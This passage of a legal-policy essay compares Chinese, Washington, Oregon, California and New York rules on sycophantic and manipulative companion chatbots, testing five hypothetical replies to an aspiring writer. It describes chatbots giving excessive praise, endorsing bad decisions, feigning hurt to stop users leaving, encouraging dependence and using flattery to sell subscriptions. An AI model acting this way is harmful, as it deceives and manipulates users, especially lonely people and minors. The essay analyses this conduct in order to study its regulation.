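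Article 8(6) is closer to the EU ban because it requires a decision. In one respect, the final text is less useful against flattery than the draft. The draft listed algorithmic manipulation, misleading information and "emotional traps" as forbidden means, and extravagant praise for a mediocre story is plainly misleading. The final text names only emotional manipulation, although "similar means" may still cover false praise. It now also requires harm to the user's rights and interests, which is an easier condition to meet than the EU's significant harm. But the regulator now has to judge whether a decision was unreasonable, while under the EU ban it only has to judge whether the person would have decided differently.

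Article 10 adds a purpose test. Companies may not make it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' minds or induce addiction and dependence. An internal plan to keep lonely users talking by having the companion agree with them more often could be evidence of such a goal. If the company had no such goal, a regulator would have to rely on the effects described in Article 8.

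### Which chatbots the measures cover

The Interim Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style and that offer continuing emotional interaction. The draft did not include the word "continuing". The final text also excludes customer service, knowledge questions, work assistants, education and scientific research if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, explain that the rules mainly target long-term companionship and do not cover a single exchange with a customer service bot.

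This leaves much flattery outside the measures. Suppose a user asks a general assistant for its opinion of a story, and it says any magazine would be lucky to publish it. The exchange is neither continuing nor especially emotional, so the measures do not apply, however false the praise. If the same user comes back every night to talk about their hopes and disappointments, the assistant may in effect have become a companion. Zhang Ying calls this functional drift and points out that the measures do not specify how frequent, long or deep interaction must be to count as "continuing".

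Zhang Ying believes that whether the measures cover a product depends mainly on the provider's intention and the product's main function, not on how people use it. But the exclusion is conditional, so a company can't avoid the measures just by calling its product a work assistant. Zhang Ying also cites a review of news reports on mental health crises involving chatbots, in which ChatGPT accounted for 71.8 per cent of the known cases. Because ChatGPT is so popular, this figure is weak evidence of whether it is riskier than a companion app, but it does suggest that rules limited to companions could miss many of the worst cases.

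Chinese companies have responded by separating companions from assistants. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the largest general assistants, announced that they would withdraw their "agents", customised characters that users could talk to and in some cases create. In Nandu N Video's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explains that a tool can turn into a companion once it remembers a user's emotional life, and that platforms have too many agents to check each one. The companies kept the assistants, so they evidently saw the legal risk in the characters. The withdrawals did not require the assistants to flatter less.

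### Duties, assessments and fines

Some duties under the measures apply even when no one has done wrong. If a company discovers that a user is becoming excessively dependent or addicted, it must remind them prominently that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind users to watch their time. When a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user faces a serious financial loss or clearly threatens their own life or health, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

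None of these steps requires the chatbot to change how it talks to a dependent user in ordinary conversation. It could keep praising every story while displaying a notice that it is an AI. Users can read the notice, know that the companion is not human, and still rely on its approval. The education scholar Yao Rong, quoted in People's Daily Overseas Edition, therefore argues that pop-ups and a minors' mode do not prove that a company has done its duty. A regulator should also ask whether the design encourages users to keep talking and become more dependent.

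The draft was stricter on this point. It required companies to assess how dependent users were and to intervene if they became addicted. The final text requires a reminder once the company discovers the problem. A company must still identify safety risks to its users, but it has less reason to look for dependence that hasn't yet led to a crisis.

Companies must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a companion service or change it substantially, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They submit the report to the provincial cyberspace authority, which reviews these reports every year and can inspect the company. The assessment must cover a list of topics including training data, crisis response, time spent on the service, and protection for minors and older people. Catering is not on the list, although the authorities could ask about it under a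 general heading for other important matters.

Where no other law provides a penalty, the authorities start with a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may fine it between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000. Fines of RMB 100,000 to RMB 200,000 apply only if the breach harmed someone's life or health. These fines are trivial for a large company and far below the EU's maximum of at least €35 million, so having to stop the service would hurt the company much more.

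### The five replies under Chinese law

Suppose that a companion app habitually answers aspiring writers in one of the five ways.

Reply A, the warm and candid one, is lawful under both the 2022 provisions and the Interim Measures. Some users may still become dependent on a companion like this, and the company must then give them a reminder, even though the reply does not cater to them.

Reply B, the extravagant praise, is the clearest example of catering. If Article 8(5) prohibits excessive catering by itself, B breaches it as soon as such praise becomes a habit. On the more likely combined reading, the regulator would also need to show that users depend on the praise and have withdrawn from other people, for instance by dropping a writing group because its members were less enthusiastic. Under the 2022 provisions, B matters only if the praise makes the app addictive or leads people to overspend.

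Reply C tells the user to leave the course now. It fits Article 8(6) best because it presses for a decision and flatters the user's idea of what real writers do. What the user loses by abandoning the course could count as harm to their interests, even if it isn't as severe as the EU requires. The company would answer that bad advice isn't emotional manipulation, and that people may reasonably give up a course to write. The 2022 provisions do not seem to apply to C at all.

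The most direct rule applies to Reply D, the show of hurt when the user says goodbye. Under Article 19, a company must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. If "goodbye" counts as such a request, the regulator does not have to prove dependence, damaged relationships or a bad decision. Repeated replies of this kind would also support a case under Article 8(5) and under the 2022 ban on addictive models.

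Reply E uses praise to sell a subscription. Duan and colleagues read Article 8(6) as covering improper pressure to spend, even if the price is not ruinous. The regulator would still have to show that the purchase was unreasonable, which is difficult if the subscription is cheap and useful. The 2022 ban on inducing excessive spending would apply more easily to an app that kept using praise to sell upgrades.

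For a 15-year-old, the chatbot's role may matter more than its reply. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, so a virtual girlfriend is illegal even if it gives only reply A. A virtual writing coach is allowed, and parental consent is required only for users under 14. Article 8(4) also forbids content that may harm minors' physical or mental health, which would strengthen a case against D and possibly C. But the measures contain no special ban on flattering minors, and it would remain uncertain whether a writing coach could legally give reply B.

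If the chatbot is a general assistant with no continuing emotional interaction, the Interim Measures do not apply to any of the five replies. Only the 2022 provisions might apply, and they would be most useful against replies D and E.

### Criticism and enforcement since July 2026

The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the central concept of "emotional interaction" as abstract and unclear. They suggest considering whether the exchanges continue over time, respond to the particular user, extend to comfort or companionship, and serve a relationship more than a task. Their proposed definition would cover services whose main function or feature is a continuing emotional relationship. This would give companies more certainty, but a flattering general assistant could more easily fall outside the definition.

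Dong and Wang also object that the measures identify vulnerable people by age alone. They would add people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems, and test users before they switch on the most immersive features. The measures already protect lonely adults better than the EU's second ban in one respect, because Article 8(5) covers every user, whether or not they belong to a listed group. Testing each user's mental state would identify some people at special risk, but it would mean collecting very sensitive information about everyone. Dong and Wang recognise this danger and want to forbid companies to use the results for commercial profiling.

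Dong and Wang also criticize the measures for not clearly distinguishing the company that runs a companion from the company that supplies the underlying model. This matters for sycophancy because flattery may come from the supplier's training, while the companion company sees its effects on users. Dong and Wang would make suppliers liable only if the suppliers knew or should have known about the risky use and did nothing reasonable to limit it.

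Zhang Linghan considers the hardest problem in practice to be that nobody has set a measurable point at which a company "induces addiction" or must intervene. Zhang Ying adds that someone absorbed in long discussions of philosophy may look much like someone who has become dependent in the usage data.

In Legal Daily's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), the legal researcher Cui Jingzi proposes turning the general bans into standards officials can check. Cui would start by forbidding two designs, making users feel guilty so that they stay and using promises of exclusivity to get them to spend irrationally. The first is reply D, and the second resembles E without the praise. Both are easy to recognise in a transcript without judging whether a compliment was deserved. Cui also warns against restricting a service merely because people have formed an emotional bond with it, which a regulator might easily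 do if dependence were the only test.

Cui was still asking for such standards on 26 November 2026. When the measures took effect in July, an official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute had described supporting standards as a next step. Since July, Chinese authorities do not appear to have published a standard for excessive catering or a penalty based on it.

Enforcement has concentrated on more visible problems. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Peng, 2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration began a four-month campaign in July to protect minors, and that its targets included AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (Cyberspace Administration, 2026) describes a separate campaign against misuse of AI, which had entered its second phase by early September and was aimed at false information, violent and vulgar content, impersonation and harm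 to minors. By July, the Shanghai authorities had removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules, according to a commentator in Nandu N Video. An official can find most of these problems in a single message or character profile, whereas Chen's argument was about harm that no single message reveals.

The changes have nevertheless affected companions that some users valued. China Newsweek's *“擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes a woman who had recreated her late boyfriend as an agent and learned four days later that the service would close. She felt she had lost him again. Another user noticed in April that the "gentle older sister" she had created was becoming colder. It used to comfort her when she was unhappy, but now refused a hug and told her she was too young. She guessed that the platform was already preparing for the new rules.

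## Washington and similar states: listed techniques and their purpose

Cui proposes forbidding a few recognisable designs rather than dependence in general, and several American states have already done something similar. From 1 January 2027, Washington will require companies to take measures against eight techniques in chatbots that children use. One of them is "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".

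Listing specific techniques has several advantages. Lawmakers don't need a theory of manipulation to know that a chatbot shouldn't tell a 12-year-old it will be lonely if she logs off, and a company can check its product against the list before releasing it. A regulator doesn't have to show that significant harm is likely, which the EU ban requires, or that a child has drifted away from friends, which the Chinese measures probably require.

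Praise is harder to put on such a list because most of it is innocent. A grandmother may call a clumsy drawing a masterpiece to please a child, and a shopkeeper may use the same words to keep the child in the shop. A purpose test lets the law cover the shopkeeper's compliment but not the grandmother's, even though only the aim differs. It also fits Eylon and Heyd's account of flattery, which depends on motive.

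### Washington's House Bill 2225

Governor Bob Ferguson signed the bill on 24 March 2026, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). It covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, points out that a definition based on what a system can do may include tutors and general assistants whose main function is not companionship.

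If the company knows that a user is under 18, or directs the chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques". The Act describes these as techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". Its examples are:

- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
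- imitating a romantic partner
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut back or delete the account
- outputs designed to promote isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
- encouraging minors to keep information from parents or other trusted adults
- statements designed to discourage breaks or suggest that the minor needs to return often
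- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The list begins with "including", so other techniques can count too. Only three of the eight examples contain the word "designed", and all three have common innocent versions. For example, a chatbot may advise a child to avoid a cruel friend, or suggest finishing one more exercise before a break. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason for a chatbot to simulate abandonment. The purpose test therefore applies mainly where the conduct alone proves little, as with the grandmother and the shopkeeper.

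The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) contains the list as the House passed it. The Senate then amended the bill, but Gluck's chart of the signed laws gives the clause on praise in the same words. The House version exempted chatbots used specifically for education, whereas the final Act exempts only narrow, curriculum-based tools that offer no open-ended companionship, so the clause on praise could apply to a writing tutor that befriends its students.

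A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Private plaintiffs can seek actual damages, which a court may triple, but not a fixed sum per violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). The Act allows private suits only for injuries to business or property, so a family whose child has only grown attached to a chatbot would probably have to rely on the attorney general.

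### What counts as "excessive praise designed to" do something

The Act does not define "excessive". A court could judge praise by merit, so that it is excessive if the work doesn't deserve it, but a judge would then have to decide how good a 15-year-old's short story is. A court could instead judge by quantity, so that a hundred compliments in an evening are excessive even if all of them are true. It could also compare the chatbot with a kind adult talking to a child of the same age. This seems closest to what people ordinarily mean by "excessive", and it would allow much generous praise for small children's drawings. But companies would have little guidance, because kind adults differ a lot in how much they praise.

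The Act also doesn't specify who must have designed the praise. It could be the company that runs the chatbot, the developer of the underlying model, or whoever wrote the character. If a platform lets users customise characters, a teenager could even create a friend who adores everything they do. Whoever designed the praise, the duty to take reasonable measures falls on the company that makes the chatbot available or controls access to it. A company that buys a flattering model therefore can't defend itself just by blaming its supplier.

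Nobody writes a language model's compliments one by one, so it is harder to say whether a trained tendency is "designed". Compliments are plainly designed if a company instructs its companion to give them to teenagers every few messages so that they stay. They are probably also designed if the developer rewards the model in training for longer conversations and the model learns that praise prolongs them. The developer has then selected the praise for its effect on use, much as a breeder can produce a sweeter apple without knowing which genes make it sweet.

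Washington's law applies less clearly to ordinary training on human preferences, which may produce flattery even when the developer wants neither attachment nor longer use. The law covers what a technique is designed to do, while the EU's wording, "objective or effect", also covers unintended effects. A court could reasonably find that nobody designed the flattery for a forbidden purpose, unless the developer noticed it and kept it because it held users' attention.

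A regulator could try to avoid this problem by relying on the general ban instead of the example, because the general ban refers to the effects of techniques and has no separate purpose test. Praise that deepens a child's attachment without being designed to might then qualify as a manipulative technique. But this reading makes the word "designed" in the example almost pointless, and courts are usually reluctant to read statutes that way.

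Under the purpose test, almost any praise from a companion app arguably serves a forbidden purpose, because the company wants customers to become attached to its virtual friends. Ordinary kindness is then protected only by the requirement that praise be "excessive". With a general assistant, the purpose may be absent or very hard to find, so much worse flattery could be lawful. The test therefore distinguishes between business models better than between flattery and friendliness.

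The test also gives engineers limited help. A filter can check replies for extravagant compliments, but it can't determine why training produced them. A cautious company might reduce all praise, including the harmless kind the test was meant to allow. It would be better to stop rewarding session length in training, since the company knows its own training goals.

### The five replies under Washington's list

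Suppose a company that runs a companion chatbot knows a user is 15, and the chatbot regularly answers in one of the five ways. The Act requires reasonable measures rather than perfect results, so a single bad reply would not prove a violation.

Reply A, the warm and candid one, is lawful. It praises one passage of dialogue, but the passage is good, and the reply isn't meant to keep the user talking.

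Reply B's praise is excessive judged by merit, and probably also by the standard of a kind adult. Whether it breaches the Act depends on its purpose. The case against the company would be strong if it had chosen this version because teenagers stayed longer with it, but the company would have a serious defence if the praise were an unwanted by-product of training.

Reply C, which tells the user to leave the course now, matches nothing on the list. It need not contain any praise, and bad advice about education doesn't obviously start or prolong an emotional relationship. Reply C would match if the chatbot also told the user to hide the plan from their parents. This is a considerable gap, since C may well be the most damaging of the five replies. The gap exists because the list covers techniques for building relationships instead of bad outcomes.

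Reply D, which shows hurt at a goodbye, matches an item on the list almost word for word. The regulator needs no evidence of design, dependence or harm.

Reply E has the most obvious purpose, selling a subscription, but the list does not quite cover it. The rule on purchases applies only when the chatbot presents them as necessary to maintain the relationship, and E presents the subscription as something a talented writer deserves. A regulator could argue that selling a subscription is a way to "prolong use". If the story were superb, however, the praise would not be excessive, and E would probably be lawful.

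### Oregon and other states

Oregon's AI companion law, enacted on 31 March 2026, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations with the purpose of reinforcing behavior" or maximising their time with it. "System" suggests a pattern, so one extravagant compliment would not be enough.

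Oregon's law doesn't require the affirmations to be excessive, though, and "reinforcing behavior" describes a great deal of ordinary encouragement. A companion that congratulates a child every time she finishes her homework is reinforcing her behavior. Read literally, the law forbids this, although few people would call it manipulation. A court might limit the phrase to behavior that benefits the company, but the text doesn't require that. A purpose test excludes ordinary kindness only if the purpose named in the law is one that kind people don't have.

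Oregon's law is narrower in other respects. It covers only systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions on emotional topics and sustaining personal conversations. A general assistant that never asks such questions may fall outside it. But the law's protections for minors apply if the company has "reason to believe" that a user is a minor, so a company that ignores obvious signs of a user's age is in a weaker legal position than it would be in Washington.

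The states also differ on emotional dependence. Oregon forbids statements that "simulate emotional dependence on the user", so a chatbot may not pretend to need the child. But the law lists these among examples of statements that would lead a reasonable person to think they were talking to a human, so a company might argue that the ban doesn't apply if its chatbot constantly identifies itself as an AI. Washington forbids outputs designed to promote the child's "inappropriate" emotional dependence on the chatbot. California's new law, which applies from July 2027, is broader, covering any encouragement to rely on a companion chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot that told a sad teenager they could always come to it when they felt low could breach California's rule and perhaps Washington's rule on prompting users to return, but not Oregon's rule on simulated dependence.

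These laws are part of a rapid expansion in chatbot legislation. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025, and by March 2026 there were 98 bills in 34 states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states that enacted laws in the first half of 2026. That count is approximate because the accompanying list names only eleven states, including California and New York, which passed their first companion laws in 2025. Hawaii's bill was then awaiting the governor's signature, and Arizona's governor had vetoed one.

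Most of the laws on MultiState's list restrict emotional dependency or manipulation of minors, but they don't all regulate the same products. Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any public service that mainly simulates human conversation, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. This broad definition avoids the argument over when an assistant has become a companion.

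### California's move from purpose to proportion

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It requires a protocol for suicidal users and a notice that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. Users known to be minors must also get a reminder every three hours to take a break. The law has no rule on praise or emotional manipulation.

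California privacy law's definition of a "dark pattern" might cover flattery by AI models. It describes a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of" subverting or impairing users' "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The usual example is a cancel button that is hard to find. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies in December 2025 that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns". The definition suits flattery that a model learned in training in one way, because it requires a substantial effect but no proof of motive. But a compliment is not obviously a "user interface", and the letter expresses the attorneys general's view, not a court's.

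SB 1119, the children's chatbot bill, at first applied this idea directly to sycophancy. In the version the Committee analysed in July 2026, "sycophantic" meant validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A reply was "excessively sycophantic" if it was likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices as much as a dark pattern would. The Committee's April analysis of a parallel bill, *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), had the same definitions. These would have covered uncritical agreement as well as praise, so they might have applied to reply C.

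Lawmakers dropped both definitions before Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". It has no purpose test and doesn't require that the praise affect anyone's decisions. The new wording is narrower, because it doesn't cover a chatbot that endorses a terrible plan without praising anyone. It is also easier to apply to learned flattery, because a company can't defend itself by showing that nobody intended the flattery.

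The context presumably includes the child's age and the quality of the work. Calling a six-year-old's drawing wonderful may be proportionate, while calling a mediocre story by a 15-year-old one of the finest ever written is not. The wording implies that some flattery is proportionate and therefore lawful. California therefore does not distinguish the grandmother from the shopkeeper, and relies on officials to judge how much praise a situation deserves.

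SB 1119 still defines dark patterns, and widens the definition from user interfaces to any "design choice" with the same effect. But it forbids them only in the design of the safety features and controls that the law requires, such as parental settings. It doesn't apply the concept to what the chatbot says.

The law is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that it had unusually wide support, including from OpenAI. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla).

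### Harm, risk assessments and audits in California

In April, an industry coalition had described defining harm as one of the most important and difficult tasks for the bill, in CalChamber's *CalChmaber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026). The final law defines a "covered harm" as any of four things that a child's use of a companion chatbot causes:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
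- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

Flattery would usually matter under the second heading, which requires severe harm. A child who becomes vain, or who likes honest teachers a little less, has not been harmed that badly. The reference to a "reasonable child" also makes it uncertain how far companies must plan for unusually fragile users, who may be the ones flattery hurts most.

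The definition mainly determines what companies must assess. From 1 July 2027, they must assess each covered harm before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must describe their methods, cite the public benchmarks and research they consulted, and explain why if they used only public benchmarks. They must also take reasonable steps against the risks they find. An update that made a chatbot much more flattering, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did, could well require a new assessment.

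The rule on disproportionate praise applies whether or not the assessment finds a risk of severe harm. Companies that admit children must also publish a general account of how they comply with it. These accounts could help outsiders compare what different companies consider too much praise.

An independent auditor must check compliance by 1 January 2029, or before release if a chatbot comes out after that date, and then every two years. The company also needs an audit before making a substantial change that increases the risk to children. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032, which will probably delay audits for many specialist companion chatbot companies. Auditors have to assess a company's policies and controls, so unless they also test the chatbot's replies, a company with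 a sensible written policy on praise might pass even if its chatbot still flatters users.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, without proving harm. Praise can therefore be unlawful whether or not the violation was intentional, though intent raises the maximum penalty. Families can sue only if the child suffered actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The bill history published by CalMatters (2026) shows that an earlier version would also have required companies to ensure that their chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to minors, but lawmakers removed that duty.

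For a 15-year-old, reply B would probably count as disproportionate praise in California even if nobody designed it to keep the user talking. So would E, unless the story deserved the compliment. D would breach a separate rule against claiming that a chatbot is capable of emotion. C again fits none of the listed rules well.

| Law | Who is protected | What is forbidden | Does purpose matter? | Is harm required? |
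|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington HB 2225 | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed at minors | Manipulative engagement techniques, including excessive praise | Yes for praise, no for simulated distress | No, except in private suits |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Users the company knows or has reason to believe are minors | Systems of rewards or affirmations, simulated dependence and distress | Yes for affirmations, no for simulated distress | Yes, because the law provides only for private suits |
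| California SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | Operating without a suicide protocol or required notices, but not flattery | No | Yes in private suits |
| California SB 1119 | Under-18s, or all users if the company does not determine age | Disproportionate praise, encouraging emotional reliance, claiming emotions | Only for the size of the penalty | No for prosecutors, yes for families |

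### Adults

For adult users, Washington requires a notice that the chatbot is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. It also requires measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. None of these rules restricts flattery, so the Act would allow a companion chatbot to give replies B and D to a lonely user who had just turned 18.

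One reason for stopping at 18 is that adults have more experience of insincere compliments. Another is that many adults would resent officials deciding how affectionate their software may be. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes such bills as attempts "to determine the contours of a healthy synthetic relationship", which is more intrusive when the user is an adult. But the Belgian man in Krook's example was an adult, and Washington recognises in its own findings that companions can influence the beliefs, feelings and behaviour of users in general.

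Adults in California may get some protection by accident, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's rules to everyone, including the one on disproportionate praise. Few companies are likely to choose this, since they would also have to limit every user to one-hour sessions until they knew the user was an adult.

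## New York: a ban on flattering minors

From January, companies in New York may not let a chatbot flatter a child at all. The attorney general won't have to show that the praise was meant to keep the child talking, which Washington requires, or that it was out of proportion, which California requires.

The best argument for the strict rule is that children can't reasonably be expected to discount praise from a machine. Adults can discount a shopkeeper's compliments because they know he wants to sell them something. A ten-year-old would need to know that a chatbot says much the same to everyone, but she never sees its other conversations. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that children's stage of development makes them more susceptible to human-like chatbots and leads them to overestimate what these systems can do. A child who thinks a chatbot is a good judge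 of stories will believe it when it calls her story brilliant.

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, helped to develop the bill. According to its fact sheet, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, children who use a chatbot for schoolwork and later turn to personal topics are more likely to treat its replies as advice from a trusted friend, which makes harm harder to recognise. The group also lists "persistent validation" as one of the ways chatbots speed up attachment.

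Proof of purpose or harm would often come too late to help. A regulator may see a company's internal documents, which are the best evidence of its purpose, only after months of litigation. Evidence of dependence appears only once a child is dependent, whereas a transcript is available straight away. Children also lose little under the ban, because a chatbot may still tell them that a line of dialogue is good when it is.

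Some of the evidence for the law doesn't concern flattery. At the signing, Hochul shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). A separate clause directly forbids such encouragement, so the flattery clause needs its own justification, presumably that constant approval leads children to trust a chatbot before it gives them dangerous advice. This is plausible, but the figures that supporters cite most often don't show whether it is true. In a Common Sense Media survey, 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52 per cent were regular users (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). The survey measures use, not its effects (Popular AI, 2026, *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*).

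### How the comparison with safety disappeared

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026, after working on it with Attorney General Letitia James's office. The original text, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), treated flattery as one way of simulating companionship and covered it only in outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". It would have barred a chatbot from praising a 14-year-old's discipline for living on 500 calories a day, but not from telling a child that her poem was the best ever written, because that praise doesn't put her safety at risk.

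The New York State Senate then amended the bill to cover all outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", and made this a separate item in a list of twelve. The signed version kept this wording, so the law also prohibits the compliment about the poem.

The amendment made the clause easier to enforce and much broader. Under the January wording, the attorney general would have had to show that the user's safety was at stake and that the chatbot had put flattery ahead of it. That comparison was the only part of the clause that separated dangerous flattery from a pleasant untruth, and the amendment removed it without a replacement. In June, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, was still quoting the January wording when it objected that such a comparison is difficult to make objectively. The amended text avoids that difficulty by forbidding the flattery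 whether or not the chatbot puts it ahead of safety.

A company might ask a court to read the comparison back into the law. The drafting history weighs against this, because legislators removed those words. They also kept a similar comparison elsewhere in the list, in a ban on outputs that optimise engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails.

Accounts of the law can make the clause sound narrower than it is. Gioino's *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* (2026) describes the forbidden flattery as "built to keep kids engaged", but the law's text contains no such purpose test. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the governor's press release doesn't mention flattery.

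The amendments also narrowed the bill in some ways. The January version would have let injured users sue for punitive damages, presumed that a chatbot which had encouraged self-harm had contributed to the injury, and stopped chatbots from calling themselves "I" or "me". Legislators dropped these three provisions before the Assembly passed the bill unanimously on 5 June, a vote reported in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026).

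### Which chatbots and users the ban covers

New York already had a law on companion chatbots, Article 47 of its General Business Law, which took effect on 5 November 2025. It defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. EACCNY, a business association, explains that companies must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and must regularly tell users they are not talking to a human. These duties protect adults as well as children but don't restrict flattery.

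The new law, Article 48, leaves Article 47 in place and covers many more products. It applies to any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes both ChatGPT and virtual girlfriends. A chatbot is exempt if it offers only customer service, or only efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, and cannot respond on other topics. Systems for a business's internal use are also exempt. A homework tutor that will also chat about a pupil's friends is not. New York therefore does not have to decide when an assistant has become a companion, as China does.

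Companies may provide the listed features only to people whom they have checked, by an approved method, and found not to be minors. Until the attorney general's rules or the state's existing age-check regulations apply, a company must offer more than one method, including one that doesn't require government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It may accept a user's word that they are under 18, but not that they are an adult. Adults who refuse the check must therefore get the same restricted chatbot as children, and the ban doesn't limit flattery of adults who pass it.

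### What counts as a violation

The law forbids "design features" that generate any of the listed outputs "at any point" in an interaction. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum is uncertain whether a single unexpected output is enough to violate the law. "At any point" suggests that it is, but "design features" suggests something more lasting about the product. I think the feature is best read as the chatbot's tendency to flatter, and one reply is evidence of this tendency but not always enough to prove it.

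New York's law is better suited than Washington's purpose test to flattery that a chatbot learns in training. A company could also argue that such flattery is not a design feature because nobody designed it, but that reading would make the law's ban on outputs that promote suicide almost useless. The same opening words introduce both bans, and hardly any company designs a chatbot to promote suicide.

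New York's ban also gives careful companies less protection. Washington and California require "reasonable measures", so companies there can point to their testing and filters. As Brinsa notes, New York offers no comparable process, and a policy against flattering children proves little about what the chatbot told a particular child. The duty falls on whoever provides the chatbot to users, even if the flattery comes from a model that another firm trained.

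Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek a court order before a violation happens, recover damages and profits, and ask for penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law does not specify whether each reply, each child or each feature is a separate violation. If each child counts as one violation, a chatbot that flattered 1,000 children could cost its operator $25 million, five times California's maximum for negligent violations. Parents can complain through a website that the attorney general must maintain, but they can't sue under this law.

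### Friendliness that the neighbouring bans cover

Several other items on the list apply to friendly behaviour directly, whether or not it flatters anyone. With minors, a chatbot may not:

- suggest that it experiences human emotions
- state or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- present anything as its personal opinion, even when the user asks for one
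- make emotional appeals
- raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to what they wrote
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than twelve hours ago

Under these rules, a product that meets Article 47's definition of a companion can hardly serve children. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum observed that unprompted emotional questions, which helped to define a companion in 2025, are now listed as unsafe features. The ban on using old information can also prevent a chatbot from being considerate in ordinary ways. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn her.

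These bans are defensible even where the behaviour is kind. A chatbot that remembers a child's troubles and asks how she feels seems more like a friend, so its praise influences her more. But the bans also mean that a chatbot can break the law by being warm, even if it never flatters her.

### The five replies under New York law

Reply B is the simplest case when the user is 15. It calls a mediocre story one of the finest the chatbot has seen, which is flattery in any ordinary sense, and the attorney general does not need evidence of purpose, harm or a changed decision.

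Reply D, in which the chatbot acts hurt at a goodbye, breaches the bans on simulated emotions and emotional appeals. The sponsors had similar behavior in mind. According to Brinsa, their memo describes chatbots that pretend to be sad when young users leave and make them feel guilty.

Reply C, which tells the user to quit the course now, is harder to classify. It may contain no praise, so the attorney general would have to argue that it is sycophancy. Researchers use that word for uncritical agreement, which fits C well. In everyday English it usually means fawning, and a company would argue that blunt bad advice is not fawning. But the law forbids "flattery or sycophancy", and "sycophancy" would add little if it only meant flattery. I think the law probably covers C, which would close a gap left by the Washington and California lists.

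Reply E, which uses praise to sell a subscription, is flattery if the story is mediocre. If the story is superb, a court would have to decide whether to follow Eylon and Heyd and count true praise as flattery when it is used to sell something.

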